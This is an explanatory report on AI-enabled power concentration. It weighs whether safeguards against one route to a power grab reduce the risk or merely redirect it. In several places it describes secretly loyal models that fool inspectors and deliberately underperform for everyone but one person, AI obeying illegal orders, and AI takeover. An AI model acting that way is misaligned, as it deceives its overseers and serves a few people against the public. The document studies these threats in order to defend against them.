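# Does blocking one route to an AI-enabled power grab reduce the risk, or only redirect it?

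## Routes to concentrated power and the value of blocking one

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of advanced artificial intelligence by one person or a small group to gain lasting control over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, count a case as extreme when AI lets a few actors acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A coup that collapses after a week would not qualify, nor would a very rich company that still obeys the courts. Power concentration differs from the more familiar risk that AI systems might escape human control, because it can happen even when the systems do exactly what their few operators want.

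In this report, a would-be concentrator is a person or small group that would take such control if it could, and a route is a way of getting it. Four routes recur in the literature: insider control of AI models, misuse of AI by a head of government, command of automated forces, and economic dominance. Many safeguards address only one of these. Funders choosing between grants and officials choosing between rules therefore need to know how much closing one route reduces the chance that someone takes control by any route.

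### The four routes

The most detailed public account of the insider route is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In its scenarios, the chief executive of a leading AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems that follow instructions. The executive orders them to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the users. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, until the company's models are designing or running weapons for the armed forces. Military inspectors who test the finished systems may miss the loyalty, because the tampering happened several generations earlier and the systems can put great effort into passing the tests. In April 2025 the three researchers thought it very difficult to do this to a prominent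 model without being noticed, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. They expected automated AI research to remove that obstacle.

A head of government starts with legal authority and needs much less concealment. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that the systems put presidential directives first, with minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead. The people who would have delayed, leaked or refused are now gone, perhaps even from bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour also lets the president use legal powers that governments lack the staff to exercise, for instance by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that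 gives career advice on large global problems, that this route does not depend on any one AI company being far ahead, since several evenly matched firms could all be selling to the same government.

On the military route, someone seizes power by force. An army might buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a stand-off with a rival state. If the developer trains them to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody decides which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order to surround the legislature. The president or general who gives that order need not command the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. An outsider with a large lead in hacking could also take over the robots, more easily if one company's AI designed most of them and repeated the same flaws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control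 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the pressure to buy automated systems, which can make refusal look irresponsible once they are faster and possibly cheaper than human operators.

Economic dominance is the slowest of the four routes to set up, and the hardest to pin to a date, because there may be no single moment when power is seized. A company automates its own research, then its staff, then a large part of everyone else's work. It takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. In Forethought's version, the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, and the chief executive has the factories make tiny drones to disable the government. The company might not need the drones. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes an actor "outgrowing the world". If it keeps a monopoly on the best AI and grows faster than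 everyone else for long enough, it ends up with more than 99 per cent of all resources, and public institutions survive but can't enforce anything it dislikes. Hadshar calls such economic routes quite speculative, and lists complications that make this one less likely. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the underlying point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a company or country at the technological frontier could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

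These routes overlap. In Forethought's most detailed scenario, the US government appoints the fictional Nathan Reeves to run a single national AI project. Reeves, an insider who holds public office, plants secret loyalties in military systems and eventually sends combat robots to the White House. Hadshar expects real cases to mix routes in this way, with people using wealth to buy political influence and using that influence to protect their wealth. This matters for the funder's question because someone who gives up one route to power may keep most of what they gained from trying it, including money, a workforce of obedient machines, and contracts.

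### Why AI removes an old obstacle

Large undertakings, including seizing a state, have historically required the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Seizing a state has required soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them could refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts have been rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too.

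In a coup, soldiers' expectations of one another matter as much as their loyalty. A mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, draws on research that treats coups as coordination games, in which each participant's best move depends on what the others seem likely to do. An officer who thinks the rest of the army will stay in barracks has good reason to stay there too. Professional norms, the legitimacy of elected government and the division of veto power among many offices all help sustain that belief. But these safeguards depend on the plotter having to win people over, and machines that obey one person would follow orders regardless of what others seemed likely to do.

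Refusal has also mattered in individual cases. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that an early-warning system's report of incoming missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* treats his decision as disobedience within a system that favoured protocol. Whether automated weapons could be designed to leave room for similar refusals is an open question.

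Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, uses the term "coalition substitution" for AI taking over the roles of the employees, soldiers, bureaucrats and judges whose consent a ruler once needed. This substitution continues after power has changed hands. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always depended on generals and intelligence chiefs who could turn on them, and that company leaders have depended on boards and senior executives in the same way. Ordinary people have held a weaker version of this leverage through their labour, but they would lose it if AI did the work, because a general strike would no longer stop anything.

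All this is reasoning from a mechanism, since nobody has yet taken a country this way. Forethought said in 2025 that its scenarios needed AI far more capable than the systems of the time, in most cases already in use inside governments and armies. Longview Philanthropy thinks steps that are hard to reverse could plausibly come within five years, but says it lacks detailed forecasts. The mechanism also has a gap, because AI systems need not obey whoever controls them. Developers could train them to refuse some orders, as people have sometimes done.

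### Enablers, safeguards and redirection

An enabler is something a route needs in order to work. Three of them come up on nearly every route.

Compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, determines how many AI workers an actor can field, and few companies control it. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

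Model access is the ability to use the most capable AI systems, especially versions with few restrictions. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and some employees work with versions that have few safety guardrails. Forethought expects fewer people to have this access as companies restrict dangerous capabilities and AI replaces the researchers who now need it for their jobs. A chief executive or head of state could still demand an unrestricted copy.

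AI obedience is the readiness of AI systems to carry out an order regardless of its legality or purpose. A secretly loyal model is obedient in this way to one hidden person. Obedience depends heavily on the model spec, a developer's published document on how its AI should behave, which the AI is trained to follow. Small changes to its wording can have large effects. In another Forethought scenario, engineers want their company's AI to observe ethical limits as well as legal ones, but managers overrule them for the sake of productivity. The system then carries out any legal instruction, which may include planting a secret loyalty in the next model.

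The routes do not depend equally on all three. A president who buys from several competing suppliers does not need exclusive model access but depends heavily on obedience. A firm trying to outgrow the rest of the world needs enormous compute and a long period in which nobody else has models as good.

A single-route safeguard makes one route harder and leaves the others unchanged. One example is a rule that no single officer may command enough robots to stage a coup. A shared safeguard acts on an enabler that several routes have in common, so it makes all of them harder. For example, AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders would hinder an executive, a president or a general. Of the eight candidate rules that Forethought lists, six address one route each and two are "cross-cutting".

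Redirection, which criminologists call displacement, is a shift from a blocked route to another route, supplier or actor. An executive who can no longer tamper with AI models might build ties with the president instead. A president whose supplier refuses an order might sign with a competitor. Or the executive might give up, leaving an ambitious official with one fewer rival.

The marginal value of a safeguard is how much it reduces total risk, given everything else in place. This can differ from how much it reduces risk on the route it blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that in 100 possible futures insiders seize power in four and other people seize it by other routes in six. A safeguard that stops half the insiders reduces total risk from ten in 100 to eight, provided those insiders give up. If one of the two succeeds by another route, the total is nine. If both do, the total is still ten,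 even though risk on the insider route has halved. The total could even rise to eleven if the safeguard weakened somebody who had been holding a rival back.

The total risk also includes a takeover by AI itself. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, Finnveden observed that anyone who thinks a takeover by people would be only a tenth as bad as one by AI must look closely at how an anti-coup measure affects the risk of AI takeover. Some measures would help with both, and Finnveden gave the example of government-mandated audits of what a model has actually learned to pursue.

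### Who has raised the question

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worried that some measures against power grabs amount to "shifting probability mass around" from one actor to another, without clearly reducing the total risk. Her profile for the same organisation gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which may make a power grab harder for a company and easier for an official. Because the safeguard gives a different actor an advantage, total risk can stay level or rise even if every blocked executive gives up for good instead of trying another route. Hadshar leans towards measures that help in many scenarios at once, but says that great uncertainty is appropriate for now.

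Longview Philanthropy also treated the question as unsettled, and included ranking interventions in the research it would fund, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. The three organisations agree that the subject is important, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Hadshar works at Forethought and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, and Forethought reports that its research was a main influence on the 80,000 Hours ranking that places extreme power concentration second among the world's problems.

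The field is very small. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the risk, fewer of them full-time, and, as of September 2025, only one public grant round, worth $4 million. The LessWrong post estimated that perhaps a dozen people were working on it full-time in mid-2026. That summer, *Detailed threat models for AI-enabled extreme power concentration*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, sought $94,000 for nine months' work on how the pathways interact. According to the proposal, existing models of the threat are too narrow and too vague to use for ranking interventions.

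Estimates of cost-effectiveness are even scarcer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones finds that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI as a whole could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for power concentration, let alone for a single safeguard against one route to it.

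There are three positions on whether blocking a single route to concentrated power reduces the risk. The first is that people seeking such power will mostly switch to another route, so a safeguard on one route is worth little. The second is that the routes all depend on the same compute, the same models and obedient AI, so money and political effort should go to safeguards that work across routes. The third is that blocking one route is worthwhile even when some people switch, because others will give up and those who switch may have a worse chance of success.

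## The case that blocking one route sends people to another

Someone who wants to take power needs only one route that works, so preventing it means guarding every route. Suppose a chief executive has a 30 per cent chance of success by tampering with AI models and a 25 per cent chance by buying political influence. A perfect safeguard against tampering would lower the executive's chance of success by only five percentage points, because the executive would buy influence instead. A perfect safeguard against buying influence would not lower it at all, because the executive would already have chosen tampering. On these assumptions, a funder who pays to close one route reduces the risk only slightly, if at all.

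The people in a position to attempt an AI-enabled power grab are also unusually good at finding other routes. They run companies, armies or governments, and some of them have authority over the safeguards. Hadshar warns in her profile for 80,000 Hours that powerful people might remove a measure once it became inconvenient. They might also attract little attention, since even other elites could struggle to tell a permanent loss of power from ordinary collusion and corruption.

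Capable AI would make it easier to adapt when one route is blocked. Existing checks on power evolved over centuries to deal with people working at human speed, and Hadshar worries that a vast AI workforce could get around them. Such a workforce would also be easier to redeploy than a human one. A firm that switched from weapons design to lobbying would have to replace most of its staff, but general-purpose AI systems could do either job, and anyone with enough money and compute could run more copies.

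Defenders have to spread their efforts across many areas. Longview Philanthropy listed twelve priority areas in its request for proposals, including autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the finances of states that no longer depend on taxing their citizens. Few people are expert in more than one of these. There can also be several ways to gain control of a single technology, such as military AI. An audit that found every secret loyalty in military AI would not stop a command structure from making the systems obey one official, or a skilled hacker from taking control of them.

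### Three kinds of redirection

Blocking one route can fail to reduce total risk because the same actor takes another route or finds another supplier, or because a different actor benefits from the block.

In a fictional scenario from Hadshar's profile, a company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development, and supplies the council's AI advisers. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex 60 per cent of the compute behind US AI systems. These advisers forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council outright, but they do not need to. An executive denied access to military robots by a safeguard could still take this route. Hadshar thinks such methods are more likely than robot armies in any case, and expects ambitious organisations to turn the public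 against their opponents and strike deals with anyone who might object.

Switching suppliers takes less effort. If a president can turn from one company to a competitor for personally loyal AI, Hadshar sees two failures, democratic backsliding inside the government and the companies' inability to agree that they would all refuse. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for this kind of risk.

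*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Three firms could plausibly agree on what they will not sell to a government, but a determined government would also have only three firms to pressure. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post on Anthropic's Mythos model, applies the same reasoning to guarded access: if one institution decides who may use the most capable AI, plotters will try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate that institution.

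### Safeguards that help a rival

Blocking one person's route to power can also strengthen someone else. Hadshar gave two examples in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, both about safeguards that people worried about coups tend to favour.

In an alignment audit, examiners test a model for hidden aims, including secret loyalties. Audits might prevent a company from staging a coup through the systems it sells to the state. But Hadshar imagines a well-intentioned company that plants a secret loyalty so that it can deactivate those systems if the government tries to seize power with them. Audits that prevent secret loyalties would prevent this one too, leaving the company less able to check an abusive government.

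Her other example is government oversight of AI companies. The authority that lets officials restrain a chief executive who is plotting a power grab may also help officials who abuse their position.

Longview Philanthropy adds a more specific version of the worry. Its list of defences against secret loyalties includes independent registries for checking that nobody has altered a model, and auditable logs of how a developer trained it. It warns applicants that a state could misuse such mechanisms to control model training. Officials who can inspect every training run for signs that a model is loyal to a chief executive are also well placed to demand that developers make it loyal to a president.

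Hadshar's oversight example is more convincing than her audit example, which depends on a company hiding an off switch in military systems and using it only for good purposes. An executive plotting to seize power would want the same switch, and outsiders could not tell which purpose it served. An honest company could get much of the same protection openly, by writing a right of withdrawal into its contract or publishing a rule that its models refuse illegal orders. Audits for hidden loyalties would leave both of these safeguards in place. Government oversight, by contrast, has to give somebody information and authority. How much it helps a would-be dictator depends on whether the overseers answer to the head of government, a court or the legislature.

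A measure that blocks one route to power can make another easier and still be worth having. Tighter information security at AI companies slows the spread of advanced capabilities, which concentrates power somewhat. But it also makes it harder for insiders to plant loyalties in models or misuse them, and Hadshar expects it to reduce concentration overall.

Publicity may also increase the number of people who attempt a power grab. Hadshar warns in her profile that drawing attention to power grabs could give ambitious people ideas and stir up opposition from those who stand to gain. It could also start a scramble, in which people who believe that everyone else is consolidating power move first to protect themselves. She recommends less adversarial language, and she changed the profile's subject from AI-enabled coups to "extreme power concentration" partly because the new phrase was duller. She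 also recommends work that power-seekers would find hard to exploit, such as alignment audits. This is compatible with the worry about audits she raised in the interview, because a plotter learns little from an audit, even if a government may still benefit from what the audit stops a company doing.

Stopping people from seizing power could in principle help a misaligned AI system, if the two were competing for the same opportunity. One participant in the online discussion of Forethought's paper on coups argued that an attempted AI-enabled coup would instead make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. Anyone attempting such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can't easily use other people to keep those systems under control at the same time. If that is right, preventing the coup also removes an opportunity for an AI takeover, and most of the risk it removes does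 not reappear elsewhere.

### Economic dominance without a plotter

Most routes to a power grab require someone to attempt one. Economic dominance is an exception because it can grow while everyone involved is just running a business or collecting taxes, so that route stays open even if nobody turns to it after being blocked elsewhere.

Hadshar's main example is the "intelligence curse", an idea Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed by analogy with countries that depend on oil or diamonds. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because they work and pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most government revenue. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions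 were strong before the oil money arrived, or because oil never provided most of its revenue. The second explanation is less reassuring, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

Restraining one company would do little to stop power from concentrating. The LessWrong post on extreme power concentration points out that income shifts from workers to owners of capital whether AI developers, chip makers or the businesses that use AI end up with the profits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern in which companies gain power through data and compute, states gain it through surveillance and automated administration, and both leave individuals with less control over their lives. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, very fast growth could also widen the differences between national growth rates and shorten the time one economy needs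 to outgrow another.

Deliberately outgrowing the rest of the world is an exception, because it does take a plan. According to Hadshar's profile, the company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, forgo gains from trade, and stop its technology from leaking to others. It would also have to accept the risk that an internal faction might later use the same method against everyone else. Few of the people a safeguard might block could do this.

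Economic change also tends to leave power with an organisation, and a few people gain control only if the organisation is already highly centralised or somebody seizes it. Safeguards against insiders would therefore still matter when power could pass from the organisation to a few people.

All this limits what a safeguard against a single route can achieve, but it doesn't show that the safeguard sends anyone to another route. If economic change would concentrate power anyway, preventing a coup only delays that outcome. Otherwise, the economic route reduces the safeguard's value only if people switch to it.

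### Routes that feed one another

The routes overlap, so an executive blocked on one can use the same money and contacts to try another. In Hadshar's account, seizing a leading company or a government makes it easier to gather wealth and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which can help set up a power grab. Confusing the public makes both easier, because people who don't understand what is happening can't organise against it. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, says Hadshar's central concern is how these dynamics compound.

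These links can also help defenders. If power grabs help people become rich and control information, preventing one also denies later attempts some of the wealth and influence they would have used. A safeguard early in the sequence could therefore reduce several risks, even if it directly addresses only one route.

Safeguards late in the sequence may also protect an institution that no longer matters. Hadshar suspects that power grabs will often come at the end of a long and messy process, by which time the world will look very different. The organisation that seizes power might be some new combination of people and AI, and rules that now protect the US government from a coup might not apply to it. However, defenders facing a late power grab would have a great deal of AI labour to help them, whereas only people can prepare for the early ones.

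### How easily one route replaces another

The opening example assumed that the chief executive could choose between two routes with nearly equal chances of success. In practice, people who might try to seize power start with very different means. A chief executive has unrestricted models and the staff who train them, but can't command troops. A general can, but usually has no say in how a company trains the AI in the troops' equipment. A president has legal authority and a large budget, but would still need a developer's help to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

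Someone who lacks the means for another route can acquire them, but this takes time and may fail. The LessWrong post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political forms. People can convert one form into another, as when a business owner funds a politician, but the post calls the four "surprisingly independent" in practice. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. If the same holds for AI-enabled power, an executive blocked on the insider route has a second choice with much less than a 25 per cent chance of success.

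The choice of route also depends on how fast AI develops. Hadshar says that a company could build a robot army quickly and in secret only after a very large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A president could demand personally loyal military systems without such an explosion. If progress is slower, a company executive blocked from one route has fewer other routes to try, while the president's options hardly change.

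AI could weaken the barriers that Mann's categories describe. Those barriers exist partly because buying people's cooperation is slow and unreliable, and Hadshar expects AI to turn wealth into labour much faster. Two people with complementary means, such as an executive and a president, could also join forces, but either could refuse to cooperate, bargain or inform on the other. The barriers may shrink a good deal without disappearing, and judging how often people get past them requires evidence from actual cases, such as past coups.

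The argument that people will switch routes is most convincing when they only have to change AI suppliers. A president who switches from one AI company to another keeps the same office, budget and plan, and loses only whatever advantage the first company's models had.

A safeguard can shift the risk from one actor to another without anyone switching routes, but this depends on one side's loss being another's gain, which is often only partly true. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a government strengthening its control at the people's expense, but adds that control is not always zero-sum. A rule that forces a company to publish its model's instructions takes a secret from the executives and gives it to everybody, including the president's opponents. The LessWrong post's author thinks military and political power are closer to zero-sum than economic power. Hadshar's worry should therefore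 apply most strongly to safeguards that decide who commands armed force or who supervises the companies that supply it.

### Balancing one check against another

Qureshi compared Hadshar's examples to the old problem of who watches the watchmen, and asked whether anyone can stop power from concentrating or can only choose who ends up with it. Hadshar replied that drafting the US Constitution probably felt similar. Each time the drafters added one power to balance another, they had to ask what would restrain the new one, until they judged the system balanced enough. She also said that many people still hold a small amount of power each, and that AI tools could help them coordinate much faster. She acknowledged that the same tools could help plotters coordinate too.

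In her examples, this could mean pairing audits of companies with limits on what a government may order its AI systems to do. It could also mean pairing oversight of companies with good AI for the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists, all of whom Hadshar wants to strengthen. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies constitutional checks and balances to AI, similarly calls for independent oversight bodies with the power to demand evidence, expiry dates on any authority given to AI systems, and public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens don't depend entirely on private companies. The LessWrong post suggests building language models with different allegiances that check one another, which would extend James Madison's principle that ambition should counteract ambition to include machines.

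Balancing has limits. According to the same post, autocracies set armed forces against each other to prevent coups more than democracies do. Democracies have relied more on norms and shared authority, which obedient machines would bypass. A balance can also fail if one side becomes strong enough to abolish the checks on it. When Qureshi asked whom to trust if people had to choose between unrestrained companies and an overbearing government, Hadshar said there was no robust answer. She said some people would rather have Google as dictator of the world and others the US government, and she could understand both sides' reasons.

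## The case that one safeguard can cover many routes

Switching to another route only helps someone trying to seize power if the new route doesn't need whatever the safeguard took away. Suppose the chief executive's two plans, tampering with AI models and buying political influence, have a 30 and 25 per cent chance of success, and both depend on AI strategists that nobody outside the company can use. If sharing those strategists with other people halved both chances, the executive's best chance would fall by 15 percentage points, from 30 to 15 per cent. Completely blocking tampering alone would lower it by only 5 points, because the executive could still buy political influence.

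People who favour shared safeguards can therefore accept that some plotters will switch. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's April 2025 report for Forethought laid the groundwork for this view by tracing many different coups to three risk factors. The first is that AI systems used as workers may be openly loyal to an institution's leader, in a way that soldiers and civil servants rarely are. The second is that these systems may have secret loyalties. The third is that a few people may have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion or strategy.

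Any one of these can be enough for a coup. Openly loyal robots would carry one out for a head of state, and secretly loyal robots would do so for a developer outside the chain of command. Exclusive access would let someone hack robots that have neither kind of loyalty, or build a private force in secret. The same advantages would also help with a conventional coup. In one scenario, most military staff rely on a single AI adviser, and a few officers hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that a coup has the army's support and has already succeeded.

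The risk factors also make one another worse. Openly loyal AI staff give an executive the help needed to plant secret loyalties. A president with exclusive access to the best AI can ask it how to get personally loyal systems into the army, and whether the systems already there would support a coup. A secretly loyal model can create exclusive access by working at full strength for one person and deliberately doing worse for everyone else. The three researchers conclude that the overall risk is higher than if the factors were independent, though they don't estimate by how much.

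These links should also help defenders, since removing one factor makes the others harder to obtain. For instance, if a company's AI systems refuse to tamper with their successors, the executive again has to recruit engineers, who might reveal the plan.

### Which routes need which enablers

Open and secret loyalty are both forms of AI obedience. Exclusive access combines model access with compute, because someone who can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over someone who can run ten, even if both have access to the model. The case for shared safeguards therefore depends on how much each route needs AI obedience, model access and compute.

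In the table, an enabler is necessary if the route works only with an unusual amount of it. It is helpful if it makes the route easier or if only some versions need it, and unnecessary if the route works about as well without it. The marks are judgements based on published scenarios, since there are no real cases.

| Route | Compute | Model access | AI obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider control of models | Helpful | Necessary | Necessary |
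| Executive misuse | Helpful | Helpful | Necessary |
| Military automation | Helpful | Helpful | Necessary |
| Economic dominance | Necessary | Necessary | Unnecessary |

An insider needs access to the company's models to plant a loyalty in them. The company's AI systems must also be obedient, because they have to do the tampering if the executive wants to keep human staff out of it. Compute matters less, because although the company needs a great deal of it to build a model that an army would buy, it would do that training anyway, and its technical staff often retrain models slightly for their research. Extra compute would still help, according to Forethought, which expects projects that use a lot of it to be more likely to produce loyalties that outsiders can't detect.

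A head of government can use AI to replace officials who would have refused to help seize power, but only if the AI obeys. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies with human help alone, so obedient AI is necessary only for power grabs that rely on AI. Having better models than anyone else would help. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses superhuman political strategy to win landslide elections, then fakes a foreign cyberattack to justify emergency powers. But a president could do a lot of damage with ordinary models from competing suppliers. Watching and prosecuting opponents on a large scale would take plenty of compute, which a government can usually rent.

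On the military route, a general whose robots refuse to surround the legislature cannot carry out a coup. Someone who hacks the robots still needs other AI systems that will do the hacking. Superior models and large amounts of compute matter for hacking and for secret weapons factories, but an officer commanding robots the army already owns needs neither.

Economic dominance, by contrast, requires a vast AI workforce and a long lead, but not AI that obeys illegal orders, because nearly everything the company asks of its AI is lawful.

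Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders would do the most across the four routes, provided that users can't avoid the refusal by switching suppliers. Three of the routes require the AI to obey. Safeguards on compute and model access have some effect on every route, but they would usually only inconvenience a president or a general, however well they were enforced.

### Why economic dominance is the hardest to cover

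A company on its way to economic dominance buys chips, trains better models, sells them, lobbies for favourable rules and reinvests the profits. Every successful technology company does the same. In Forethought's scenario, the first clearly illegal order is to make drones for use against the government. AI that followed the law would refuse it, but the company would still have the factories, the robots and trillions of dollars.

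The earlier steps are hard for an AI system to recognise as part of a power grab. Forethought gives lobbying as an example of misuse that is hard to separate from legal activity, and notes that some patterns show up only over many sessions. A model drafting one letter to a senator cannot detect that ten thousand other copies are writing to the rest of the legislature. Reviewing logs afterwards could reveal the pattern, but the reviewer would need a law against it in order to act.

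The Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) describes how a lead could become permanent. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But after AI can do most human work, growth might keep speeding up, and the leading country might pull further ahead until it outgrew the rest of the world. Davidson considers a single company less likely to do this, but still calls it "strikingly plausible".

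The leader might not have to take anything from anyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system would dominate economically. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim nearly all of those resources. If it could claim only a share proportional to its output, space would prolong the dominance it already had.

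Compute and model access are necessary for economic dominance, so in principle a safeguard on either could prevent it. But governments would have to cap how many chips a successful business could buy, or make it give competitors access to its best product. Both demands are much more contentious than a ban on helping with coups. They might still not be enough, because several evenly matched AI companies could together replace taxpayers as the main source of government revenue.

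Forethought proposes that AI systems in private companies should refuse to help executives escape oversight by their boards or shareholders. This could stop a few people from taking over a dominant company, but it wouldn't stop the company from becoming dominant.

### Forethought's eight rules

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose eight candidate rules for the use of AI, but say they are very uncertain which would be most effective. Their Forethought report lists the coup path that each rule would block, and describes two rules as cross-cutting. One is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help people break it. The other is that developers should share general-purpose AI for intellectual work and strategy as widely as they safely can, ideally with the public or, if that is too risky, with company staff, auditors, and both the executive and the legislature.

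The other six rules each go with a particular path:

- AI systems should refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get round a developer's security.
- Armies should use AI from several independent developers, so that one developer's secret loyalties can't spread through the whole force.
- Military commands should divide control so that no individual has enough AI systems to stage a coup.
- Developers and governments should use powerful hacking AI to repair critical systems before that AI spreads.
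- AI weapons research should have substantial government oversight, so that nobody can build an army in secret.
- Government AI should not serve a party or help officials consolidate their power.

A safeguard against one of the report's coup paths can cover several of the four routes, even though only two of the eight rules are cross-cutting. The paths are narrower than the routes. Most are different ways of getting control of armed force, and people in very different positions could use the same one. Repairing the software in military robots protects them from a chief executive, a president and a junior officer alike. Buying from several developers makes a coup harder both for an insider at one of them and for a president who has made a deal with that insider.

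The cross-cutting rules also have gaps. Planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, which is one reason there has to be a separate rule against it. Sharing strategic AI does little to stop a president who already has obedient robots. And developers can't safely publish models that design weapons, because doing so could help terrorists or hostile states. But a coup is most likely when only one actor has a dangerous capability, so the report recommends that several government bodies oversee these models.

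None of the eight rules limits compute directly, although the report elsewhere recommends more transparency about who uses it. None of them prohibits lawful economic dominance either, though sharing AI widely might slow it. The list therefore supports a moderate version of the position. Starting with measures that work on several routes makes sense, but nothing in the report suggests that the two broadest rules would make the other six unnecessary.

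### Helping people understand what is happening

Hadshar also supports a different kind of shared safeguard. When Qureshi asked how to choose among so many threats, Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if she had to pick one area, it would be helping people make sense of what is going on. This work helps against power grabs, economic concentration and other problems that AI may cause. She contrasted it with auditing models for secret loyalties, which could prevent a coup by a secretly loyal army but does little for a society whose members are gradually losing their influence.

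According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, takeovers usually need secrecy because too many people would object if they knew. This kind of work is therefore useful on many routes, though what people need to know depends on the route. A company's board and regulators need to know how good its unreleased models are, and who is using them for what. A legislature needs to know what instructions the executive has given to government AI. Soldiers need to know whether a coup is really succeeding, and an officer with a second, independent source of advice would be harder to fool.

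Better understanding can also help against a company that gains economic dominance without breaking any laws, a route that few other shared safeguards address. A legislature that sees this dominance coming can change competition law or the tax system while it still has the power to do so.

Some of the proposed tools are for everyone. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) include a kind of search engine for the future that would estimate the chance of an event about as well as the best human forecasters. Forethought also imagines automated political analysis that would make it obvious when someone powerful was acting out of self-interest.

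Hadshar thinks that some smaller groups may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole. She expects that in 10 or 20 years, journalists and the US Supreme Court will have to use AI to gather and analyse information if they are to keep up. This could create a new weakness. A journalist might investigate an AI company using a model the company had trained, and its output might be subtly biased towards the company. Rich organisations would also have better private models and more compute to run them, so a court using a public version could fall further behind even as its tools improved.

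For this reason, the 2025 Forethought report recommends giving trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. In the United States, however, Forethought's policy post says that a recent executive order will give parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Understanding is also of limited use to people who can no longer strike or resist. Hadshar worries that a flood of new wealth could persuade people to accept the loss of their political power. According to the policy post, better public information won't stop a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but it should help more when someone erodes checks on power slowly.

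Some of these tools could help plotters too. A coup is hard to organise partly because it is dangerous to ask a colleague to join one. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI mediators that could take each side's private terms and propose a deal without revealing them, and services that could introduce people whose private wishes match. A general and a chief executive could use such tools to find each other and agree on terms, with less risk that one would report the other. Forethought warns that confidential versions could enable price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, and could let AI companies collude against everyone else.

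Forethought still expects some coordination tools to do more good than harm, partly because they would help the rest of society organise against these abuses. It isn't confident which tools those are. Most of the danger seems to come from confidentiality. A public forecast or fact-check gives plotters and their opponents the same information, whereas a private mediator could give plotters the trust they lack. A funder looking for a shared safeguard therefore has better reason to begin with tools that make information public. Private communication is still valuable, because people organising against an abusive government need it as much as plotters do.

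### When everything depends on one safeguard

A safeguard that covers many routes can fail on all of them at once. Forethought makes this point about proposals to merge all of a country's frontier AI development into one government project. A single project could put more effort into security and would have no domestic competitors to race. But the army and the civil service would get all their AI from one source, so one secret loyalty or software flaw could affect every system they used. Nobody outside the project would have models good enough to check its work, and the AI systems auditing it internally might have secret loyalties too.

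A shared rule can fail in a similar way. If every developer trained its models on the same text about which orders to obey, someone who found a loophole could use it in the army, in the tax office and at the company training the next model.

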